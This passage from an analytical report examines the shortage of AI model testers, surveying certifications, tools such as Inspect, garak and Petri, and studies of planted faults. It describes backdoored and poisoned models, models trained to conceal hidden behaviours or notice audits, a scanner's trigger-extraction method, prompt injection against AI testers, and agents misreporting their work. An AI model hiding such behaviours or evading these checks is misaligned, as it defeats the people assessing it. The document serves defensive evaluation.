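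| CompTIA SecAI+ | Supply chain attacks in general | Yes: model evaluation, guardrail testing | Not listed | Suggested lab software includes Ollama, which runs open models |
| ISACA AAISM | Supply chain management in general | In general terms | Security metrics only | Not listed |
| ISACA AAIA | Not listed | Testing methods | Audit sampling | Not listed |
| ISC2's planned certification | Possibly, under "model security" | Yes, in general terms | Not listed | Unclear |

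A course can teach more than its outline lists. Still, someone could pass most of these exams knowing that a model needs testing, but not that it could give 300 clean answers in a test and still fail 20 times a day in use. This part of the gap should be fairly easy to fix. An instructor could teach the 3/*n* rule in an afternoon, along with the reasons it fails when testers rephrase the same few questions. It would take longer to teach students to notice when past queries are a poor guide to future ones.

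### Universities and fellowships

*Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (Geller, 2026) describes colleges rushing to create AI security programmes, which are still less common than ordinary cybersecurity or general AI courses. Few institutions teach the more mathematical American programmes in "Security of AI", and their students can skip the unit on model evaluation. A new degree also takes years to produce graduates, so it does not help an organisation that needs to assess a model now.

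The most direct training in behavioural testing probably comes from AI safety research. ARENA, a bootcamp in London that lasts about a month, has published its course material for free. In the evaluations section, students design test questions, run them on a language model and build simple agents to test. MATS, a fellowship, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. Both take small groups and are mostly meant for people who can already program and know some machine learning. Their graduates tend to go to AI companies, research groups and specialist evaluators, so few will join an insurer. But an engineer at an insurer could work through ARENA's material without attending.

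The Linux Foundation also offers free training, but its course *Secure AI/ML-Driven Software Development* mainly teaches programmers to use AI coding assistants safely. It would help them write safer code but wouldn't prepare them to test an open model.

### Who can get a certificate

The entry rules for ISC2's new certification suit security staff much better than others who test how models behave. According to Poireault, candidates need four years of paid, full-time experience in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity, and a year's experience in at least two of the exam's subject areas. Anyone with an active CISSP, ISC2's best-known certificate for experienced security staff, is exempt from all these requirements.

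A CISSP holder who has never worked on an AI system would therefore qualify, but an actuary with twenty years' experience of estimating failure rates would not. That is reasonable for a certificate in securing AI systems. But an employer would be wrong to require it for testing a help-desk model, because that would exclude the person best able to interpret the results.

All of these credentials also go to individuals, but testing the insurer's model takes a security engineer, an actuary and a claims manager who can work together. Three certified security engineers might not know when an answer about flood cover is wrong, and the mixed team might test the model well without any AI certificates.

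Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course*, for staff of American government agencies, comes closer to this wider job. It separates red-teaming from assurance, the work of gathering documented evidence that a system is trustworthy enough for its purpose. A red team has done its job when it gets the help-desk model to reveal a customer's details. Someone else must then decide whether the repaired model is good enough to use, and be able to defend that decision.

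### Could AI assurance become a profession?

The UK government would like training and certification to close the gap. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), it planned to bring together a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics for people who assess AI systems, and then a framework of the skills they need. These would be steps towards professional certification or registration.

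A profession can take away a member's right to practise, which a training company can't. An accountant who signs off false accounts can lose that right, so even people who know nothing about accounting have some reason to trust the signature. Most organisations that buy AI testing can't check the work themselves either. A voluntary code is much weaker than a licence because a bad assessor can ignore it, but customers could at least ask assessors whether they follow it.

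Restricting entry to the field is risky while experts still disagree on its methods, because a registration scheme based on today's methods could make them harder to replace. Strict entry rules also tend to reduce the number of people who can do a job and raise what they charge. That might be justified for surgeons, but here it could make the shortage worse. Optional registration, open to people from statistics and machine learning as well as security, would avoid most of these problems.

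### Helping employers describe the job

ISC2 is also trying to help employers, who often don't know what to ask for while the job roles are still unsettled. It announced the Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition on 20 October 2026 and planned a first meeting in November. Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, reports that the coalition will produce toolkits rather than new standards or frameworks. The toolkits are meant to help employers write job descriptions and hire and develop staff, and to help candidates work out which skills they need. ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, hopes to have the first toolkits by spring 2027, with some companies trying them out. ISC2 expects to make them available to everyone eventually.

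Beale says companies lack resources on how to advertise and fill these jobs, even as NIST and others update their frameworks. Beale also says banks and hospitals describe the jobs very differently. Part of that difference is probably justified, because a hospital, unlike a bank, needs someone who can tell when a model's advice about drug doses is dangerous. But both need someone to verify the model file, run the tests and calculate a failure rate. A shared description of that work would help employers fill these jobs and make the shortage easier to measure, because researchers could count adverts that use the same words.

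But toolkits don't train anyone. If two hospitals compete for one capable tester, better adverts may help the right hospital find that person, but the other will still go without. ISC2 also has a conflict of interest, since it will advise employers on what to look for while selling a certificate they could look for. Beale told Poireault that the certification would be only part of the answer.

### How much training takes place

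The best figures on training rates come from the UK government's 2025 study, which covers 2024. It found that 65% of cybersecurity businesses expected demand for AI skills to grow over the following year, but only 42% had given their staff any AI training. So at least 23% of businesses expected demand to grow but had provided no AI training.

These companies sell security, so the average insurer or hospital has probably done less. The figure also counts "any" AI training, which would presumably include an hour on writing better prompts, and it doesn't measure training in how to test models. Training has very likely become more common since 2024, because most of the certificates in the table are newer than the survey.

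Lack of time seems to be one obstacle. Infosecurity Magazine reported in June 2026 that most cybersecurity teams struggle to find time for training on new threats. If all four members of a team take a five-day course, the employer loses 20 working days. Sending one person takes only five days, but the employer loses the skill if that person leaves. Small organisations face the hardest choice, because they may have nobody to cover for their only security specialist.

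Assessment skills also fade without practice. An engineer who learns to read pickle instructions in March and doesn't need to until November will have forgotten much of it. An organisation that adopts one open model a year may not give its staff enough practice to stay good at assessing models, even after a good course. It may make more sense for such an organisation to train someone to choose and supervise an outside tester.

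### Do certificates predict ability?

Employers often treat ISC2's certificates as a proxy for knowledge and experience, according to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026). The certificates are a good proxy only if capable people are much more likely than others to pass the exam.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job testing models, and ten of them could do it properly. Eight of those ten have passed a certification exam, but so have 18 of the other 90. The employer then has 26 applicants with the certificate, of whom only eight can do the work. The certificate triples the chance that an applicant is capable, from 10% to 31%, but an employer that relied on it alone would still hire the wrong person about two times in three. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would probably vary considerably between exams.

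For its exam, ISC2 surveyed 10,000 volunteers about the work that AI security staff do. Its chief operating officer, Casey Marks, says the pilot will help to show whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". But an exam can be reliable, in that the same person would get a similar score on another day, and still measure the wrong thing.

Practical exams are better suited to this because they more closely resemble the job. GIAC candidates have to get real tools working, and someone without the skills would struggle to pass a 24-hour red-teaming exercise. CompTIA's *SecAI+* includes some performance-based questions, but candidates get 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, which leaves no time to read a few hundred answers from a model and notice that one in fifty is subtly wrong.

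Evidence from other kinds of security training is a reason for caution. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. The researchers sent fake phishing emails and trained some of the people who fell for them. The trained group's failure rate was less than two percentage points lower than the untrained group's. Courses for model testers may well do better, because learning a technical skill over five days is very different from avoiding a bad link. But the trial shows that widely used training can have very little effect, and that researchers can measure that effect.

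A similar trial for model testers could be much smaller. Suppose 30% of untrained security staff can find a fault that researchers have planted in a small model, and a course raises this to 50%. A trial with about 90 trained and 90 untrained people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. ISC2 could also ask a few hundred of its pilot volunteers to look for planted faults after the exam. Checking whether people with high scores find more of them would provide far better evidence than a survey of whether employers like the certificate.

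Employers can test applicants themselves without waiting for such a study. The insurer could give its shortlisted applicants an afternoon to test a small model, then ask them how often it gives wrong answers about insurance cover and how sure they are of that estimate. The claims manager and the actuary could mark the results together.

### The case for certification

Certificates are most useful to employers that can't judge applicants themselves, such as organisations with no model tester. ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) argues that the profession has no globally recognised way to validate AI security expertise. If a certificate gained that recognition, employers could assume that every holder knew certain basics, such as what a poisoned model is, and spend the interview on harder topics.

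A recognised exam also gives staff a goal and managers a reason to pay for study time. For someone with no degree in machine learning, it may be the only affordable way to show they have learned the subject. Beale told Axios that employers and ISC2 members had kept asking for a separate AI credential even after ISC2 added AI questions to all nine of its existing exams.

This argument depends on employers settling on one or two credentials. Applicants can already choose between SecAI+, AAISM, AAIA, GIAC's certificate and OffSec's, with ISC2's to follow, and GIAC planned to have four AI certificates by the end of 2026. An employer that is hiring to gain expertise already needs some to know which of these to trust.

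### How quickly the syllabuses date

CompTIA published the SecAI+ objectives in 2025, launched the exam in February 2026 and expects to retire it about three years later. Someone could therefore sit an exam in early 2029 that follows an outline from 2025, although CompTIA says it reviews its questions. ISC2's entry-level certificate kept its original outline even longer, from the exam's launch in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, until September 2026 (ISC2, 2026). ISC2 updated individual questions during that time, but only within that outline.

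Courses can change faster than exams. *Why SEC545* (Abugharbia, 2024) presented the SANS course in November 2024. SANS has offered it in one-day, three-day and five-day versions, and the five-day version was in testing by February 2026, according to SANS Institute's *5-day BETA SEC545*. These changes are a good sign for new students, but two people who list SEC545 on their CVs may have had very different training.

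ISACA responds that its exams focus on core knowledge that will stay relevant for the foreseeable future. That is a sensible way to design an exam, but most of the outlines leave out the topics that stay relevant longest, such as sampling and error rates, and devote plenty of space to current attacks and regulations.

### Who profits from the shortage

The sellers of these credentials benefit if employers believe skills are scarce. ISC2 (2026) mentioned "talent shortages" when promoting its planned certification, and GIAC cited "surging demand" for verified expertise in AI security when announcing its AI exams. Both statements may be true, but demand for verified expertise doesn't show that a particular exam verifies it.

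ISACA's *Build trust in AI security, today and tomorrow* promotes an article on why on-the-job training "simply can't offer" the preparation that AI threats require. This seems wrong for assessing open models. A security engineer at an insurer who spends two weeks testing the company's own model with a claims manager will probably learn more about how it fails than they would by studying for a 90-question governance exam. Such practice works best when an experienced tester can point out mistakes, and most organisations don't have one.

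## Can tools and shared test results replace scarce experts?

Tools can already do much of the repetitive work of testing an open model, and shared results could spare organisations from repeating one another's tests. Someone still has to choose the tests and decide whether the results apply to the organisation's own model and purpose. This takes less time than doing everything by hand, but most of it requires the scarcest skills.

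### Test software

Inspect is free software for testing language models, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Meridian Labs. According to its documentation, a test has three parts: a dataset, a solver, and a scorer. The dataset is typically a table with a column of prompts and a column of ideal answers or grading guidance. The solver gets the model's answer, in the simplest case by sending the prompt once. The scorer compares that answer with the ideal answer or guidance.

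One row of the insurer's table might pair the question "Does my policy cover flood damage?" with the guidance "Only if the customer bought the flood option". An engineer who knows some Python could probably get a test with 300 such rows running within a day or two. Inspect can test models on the insurer's own hardware, and it comes with over 200 ready-made tests, though none covers this insurer's policies.

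An inexperienced user could easily misread the results. When Inspect uses a language model to grade the answers, the default grader is the model under test. A model that misunderstands flood cover may also misread the guidance and pass its own mistakes. The engineer can choose a different grader with one setting, but has to know that the choice matters.

Inspect can also report a standard error, which measures how much a score is likely to vary by chance. The usual formula is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* is the number of answers. If all 300 answers pass, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, which looks like certainty, but the 3/*n* rule shows that the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

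garak works more like a security scanner. Its home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, gives its aim as to "lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning that organisations without specialists should be able to do basic security tests. It has more than 190 probes, according to garak's package page, for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, data leakage and prompt injection. Each probe sends a set of prompts and collects several answers to each. Detectors, which are mostly classifiers or keyword searches, then decide which answers failed. Users can run garak on a bare model or on a whole application, so the insurer could test its help desk with the filters on.

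garak's *FAQ* is refreshingly frank about the results. To the question of whether they have scientific validity, the answer is "No". A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes aren't comparable. If a model passes 95% of one probe's prompts and 80% of another's, the second weakness isn't necessarily the worse one. Someone has to read the failures, and garak keeps every prompt and answer so that they can.

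Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for people who already know something about red-teaming. It can reword, translate or encode an attack prompt, send the versions to a model and score the replies.

| Software | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Prompts, grading guidance, a model | Scores and full transcripts | Whether the prompts resemble real use and the grader is right |
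| garak | A model or a whole application | Pass rates for each probe | Which failures matter for this use |
| PyRIT | An attack goal and a choice of methods | Attack attempts with scores | What to attack, and whether an attack did real harm |

Software replaces expertise most completely where the right answer is already known. Tencent's free AI-Infra-Guard has over 1,400 rules for spotting known flaws in more than 75 AI programs and components, including the servers that run open models. Yang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that ordinary vulnerability scanners often lack entries for these programs and can't interpret version numbers like "b7824". Once someone has worked out a rule, anybody can apply it. This helps because, as Yang and colleagues note, individuals and small teams with limited security expertise often run this software. But they argue that fixed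 rules can't determine whether a model's behaviour is safe, so their tool uses another language model to judge the answers.

### AI agents that question other models

Anthropic's Petri automates more of the behavioural testing. A person writes a short description of a scenario, called a seed. An "auditor" model then plays the user over several turns and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic says researchers can use Petri to test many ideas about a model "with only minutes of hands-on effort".

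Anthropic's *Petri* describes the tool's first release, which came with results for 14 models on 111 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, for a total of 181. Two auditor models ran each scenario once and three judges scored every transcript, giving 362 conversations and 1,086 sets of scores per model. A person who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need about 60 hours to read them all, so the tool saves a lot of time.

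The scores run from 0 to 1, but Anthropic warns that they are mainly useful for comparing models, because the averages depend on how many scenarios could provoke the behaviour. A deception score of 0.05 doesn't mean that the help desk will deceive 5% of customers. Comparing two runs is also difficult. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that by default the auditor makes up new data and user replies for each run. If the insurer fine-tunes its model and the score gets worse, the cause could be the fine-tuning or a different conversation.

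Models may also detect that they are being audited. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, so many of the audits must still have looked staged. A deployer has an advantage because it owns the real instructions and tools, and Anthropic now offers an add-on to Petri that uses them. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that people will see its results as neutral.

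### How often do agents find a planted fault?

An agent can run thousands of conversations and still miss a fault. To measure this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained hidden faults into Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They chose 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Combining two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it produced 56 faulty models.

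An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each faulty model and then listed ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools, and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
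| Chat, plus a method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last row shows the best result for any tool, and even there the agent failed about two times in five. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the faulty model, which a deployer doesn't know about a model it has downloaded. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest. For the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

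Surprisingly, extra information sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those that didn't, and many pursued ideas from the summaries. In one case, the summaries clearly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents mistook this for flattery. A person with little experience of testing models could easily make the same mistake.

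Petri did help agents find some faults. Agents with its summaries spotted the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 for agents that could only chat with the model. This fault matters to the insurer because the model may agree with a customer who wrongly insists that a policy covers flood damage.

Even when the agent succeeds, a person still has to find out which of its ten guesses is right. The agent would also produce ten guesses about a model with no planted fault, because its instructions require ten. So the insurer can treat the list only as a set of leads to check.

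A newer, larger agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those from ordinary training. They also cite an earlier experiment in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. That is a higher rate than the agent's, but four teams and one model are too few for a fair comparison.

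### Scanning a model for backdoors

Random test prompts almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, tries to get the trigger out of the model itself. It uses the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

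1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. A backdoored model often produces pieces of its poisoned training data.
2. It looks for strings of text that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and calculates a score.
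4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × divergence

Attention here measures how much the model draws on the candidate string when processing the rest of the prompt. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately, so attention is low for a real trigger. Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains, and it also falls when a trigger controls the output. The strings with the lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

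The scanner doesn't always need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, one piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But results varied among larger models, and near misses revealed nothing in the Llama poisoning experiment, so an inexact trigger won't reliably expose a backdoor.

| Models scanned | Number | Scanner raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
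| Backdoor that gives a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

These are good results, and the scanner beat two earlier methods on the same kinds of model. But it was tested on only 13 clean models, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 clean answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, while the largest open models have nearly 3 trillion.

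The test backdoors may also have been unusually easy to find. The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and for the fixed-reply backdoor they poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples. Souly and colleagues planted a working backdoor by poisoning 0.00016% of the training text. The scanner depends on memorisation, and a model might memorise such a small share of poisoned text much less strongly.

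Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other kinds. The last step also needs a definition of a suspicious change. The researchers used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code. If a backdoor made the insurer's model approve any claim that mentioned a certain garage, somebody would have to think of that possibility and then design a third measure to detect it.

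Other researchers have tried different ways to find triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that analyses the weights without running the model. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, the tests covered only two small models, and an attacker who knows the method can train the model to defeat it. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on a meaning, such as the idea that the year is 2028, instead of a fixed string. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor did.

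*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that sometimes finds phrases related to a backdoor's trigger but not the trigger itself. For a backdoor that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set it off. A specialist might guess the trigger from these phrases, but an IT team that tried them and saw nothing happen might conclude that the model was clean.

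### What organisations could share

An organisation can also use testing that others have done. It might find a published government evaluation, rely on the checks a model hub runs on every upload, or choose from a catalogue of models that a company has vetted.

| Shared help | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluation | An original model and a lot of specialist time | Scores and results of attacks | Whether the results apply to this copy and this use |
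| Hub checks | Every uploaded file | A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" | What the scanner looked for |
| Vetted catalogue | Models that the catalogue's owner selects | A shorter list to choose from | What the owner checked |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that government evaluations can be valuable. It used an automated system to develop new hijacking attacks, and few deployers could build such a system themselves. But the assessment covers only the original model and one compressed version, and CAISI has since stopped publishing.

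Calling a model "vetted" can mean very little. Microsoft offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its platform for AI models. This scan is a useful check on the files, but a model could pass it and still give terrible advice about insurance. A buyer should ask a catalogue's owner for the test results as well as the list of models.

Hubs could also scan for backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their method with hubs in mind. But nearly all models are presumably clean, so false alarms could far outnumber real backdoors. Suppose a hub scans 10,000 models, five of which have a backdoor, with a scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. (Apart from the 88%, these numbers are invented.) The hub would find four or five backdoors and raise about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to check the alarms, although Microsoft's scanner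 supplies the suspected trigger with each one, so an expert could check many of them quickly.

### 80,000 hours or 12,000?

Suppose 1,000 organisations want to use the same open model, and each spends 80 hours testing it. That comes to 80,000 hours, much of it spent on the same tests. Now suppose a team of specialists spends 2,000 hours on one thorough assessment and publishes it, and each organisation spends 10 hours on local checks. The total is 2,000 + (1,000 × 10) = 12,000 hours, a saving of 85%. On these invented figures, sharing saves time with as few as 29 organisations, because each one saves 70 hours and the shared assessment takes 2,000.

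The saving in scarce skills might be even larger. If every organisation tests alone, all 1,000 need somebody who can test a model. With a shared assessment, a few specialists do most of the difficult work, and the local checks can be simpler.

The calculation assumes that all 1,000 organisations use the same model for similar purposes, which is unlikely. The next table uses different assumptions, but its numbers are also invented.

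| Situation | Shared hours | Local hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tests alone | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| One model, similar uses | 2,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| One model, very different uses, 60 local hours each | 2,000 | 60,000 | 62,000 |
| Ten versions in use | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Ten versions, each in four modified forms | 80,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

Most of the saving from sharing test results disappears when organisations use a model for different purposes, because a hospital learns little about a model's answers on drug doses from a test of its answers on insurance. New versions alone reduce the saving less, as long as many organisations use each one. Modified copies reduce it the most. Ten versions in four forms each make 40 different models, and with only 25 users per model, it would take less work for every organisation to test alone.

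The last row is too pessimistic if specialists can reuse their work. Suppose the first assessment takes 2,000 hours and test software cuts each of the other 39 to 300. The shared work then takes 13,700 hours and the total is 23,700, still a saving of 70%. Sharing and automation therefore complement each other. But somebody would have to pay for all 40 assessments, and an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data is the only user of that copy, so it has nobody to share the assessment with.

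Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one insurer overlooks a weakness, its own customers suffer, but the same mistake in a shared assessment could mislead all 1,000 organisations. A few independent assessments would cost more but make this less likely.

### Will stronger AI remove the shortage?

The best reason to think tools can replace scarce experts is how quickly AI has improved at security work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that one automated penetration-testing tool became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models released around November 2025. After Mozilla began using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, it made 423 security fixes to the browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

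A model that can do this can surely draft 300 questions about flood cover, run them, grade the answers and calculate an upper bound. If AI takes over 70 of the 80 hours an organisation needs to test a model, an expert can serve eight organisations in the time one used to take. The shortage then shrinks if demand for testing grows less than eightfold.

But better AI can also create more work for experts. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices, used to find that about 15% of the security reports they received were correct. In 2025, AI-written reports flooded in and this fell to 5%. The reports have since become much better, which is very good for cURL's users, but the maintainers now spend "multiple hours a day looking at good bug reports".

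A flaw in a browser is also easier to confirm than a help desk's wrong answer about a disability claim, because an attack on a browser either works or doesn't. An AI tester may make the same mistake as the help desk and miss it.

AI agents can also give a misleading account of their own work. Happe and colleagues warn that a model may invent reasons for an action after taking it. An organisation without an expert might read only the agent's report and be unable to tell whether it is accurate.

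A model under test can influence an AI tester, because the tester reads whatever the model produces and that text could contain hidden instructions, just as a customer's document could hijack the help desk. Yang and colleagues designed their auditing tool to treat everything it examines as untrusted. This lowers the risk, but somebody has to check that the protection works.

False assurance can be worse than none. An insurer that knows it hasn't tested its model may keep the model away from customer records. If the model passes an automated test, the insurer may give it access to those records, and a fault that the test missed will then do more damage.

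### Can people lose the skill to check?

People who rely on automation may get worse at the work it does. Happe and colleagues cite medical studies suggesting that doctors who rely on AI diagnosis can become less able to work without it. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it contradicts one's own judgment. Someone who approves 500 correct AI grades in a row will probably read the next answer less carefully.

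If AI does all the testing, the next generation of testers might never learn the skills needed to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted a similar problem in automated plants in 1983. The people who supervised those plants had learned their skills by running them manually, and their successors might never get that practice.

This argument is plausible, but Happe and colleagues apply it to penetration testing and did not measure any loss of skill. It also applies poorly to organisations that have never tested a model, since they have no skill to lose. An engineer there who starts using Inspect and reads the transcripts would probably learn a lot about how models fail.

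Organisations can guard against the loss without much work. The insurer's claims manager could grade 30 answers a month before seeing the AI's grades, and a colleague could slip a few wrong answers into the pile. This would keep the manager in practice and show how often the AI grader makes mistakes.

### What an ordinary IT team can do now

With current tools, an IT team without an AI specialist could do a good part of an assessment. The division of work below is a judgment based on the evidence above, since nobody seems to have tested how well such teams do.

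| Task | IT team with tools | When it needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Find known flaws in AI software | Yes | An update stops the model from working |
| Run public benchmarks | Yes | The score differs from the published one for no clear reason |
| Compare a compressed copy with the original | Yes, by running the same tests on both | A small difference could be due to chance |
| Try known jailbreaks | Yes | The system can reach sensitive data, so new attacks matter |
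| Test answers for a particular use | Only with staff who know the subject | Someone has to choose a fair sample and estimate the failure rate |
| Look for hidden behaviour | It can start an auditing agent | Someone has to work out which leads are real |
| Look for a backdoor | Perhaps, if a scanner supports the model | Always, to interpret the result |

People who are not AI specialists could do some of this work. The insurer's actuary could deal with the sampling and the small differences, and the claims manager could grade the answers. Specialist evaluators are most needed for the new attacks, the hidden behaviour and the backdoors.

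An organisation can reduce how much specialist work it needs. If it picks a popular model that others have tested and leaves the weights unmodified, it can use more of the published results. If it also gives the model no access to sensitive data, a fault that everyone missed will do less harm. Organisations that want an open model so that they can fine-tune it on their own records will need a specialist for longer.
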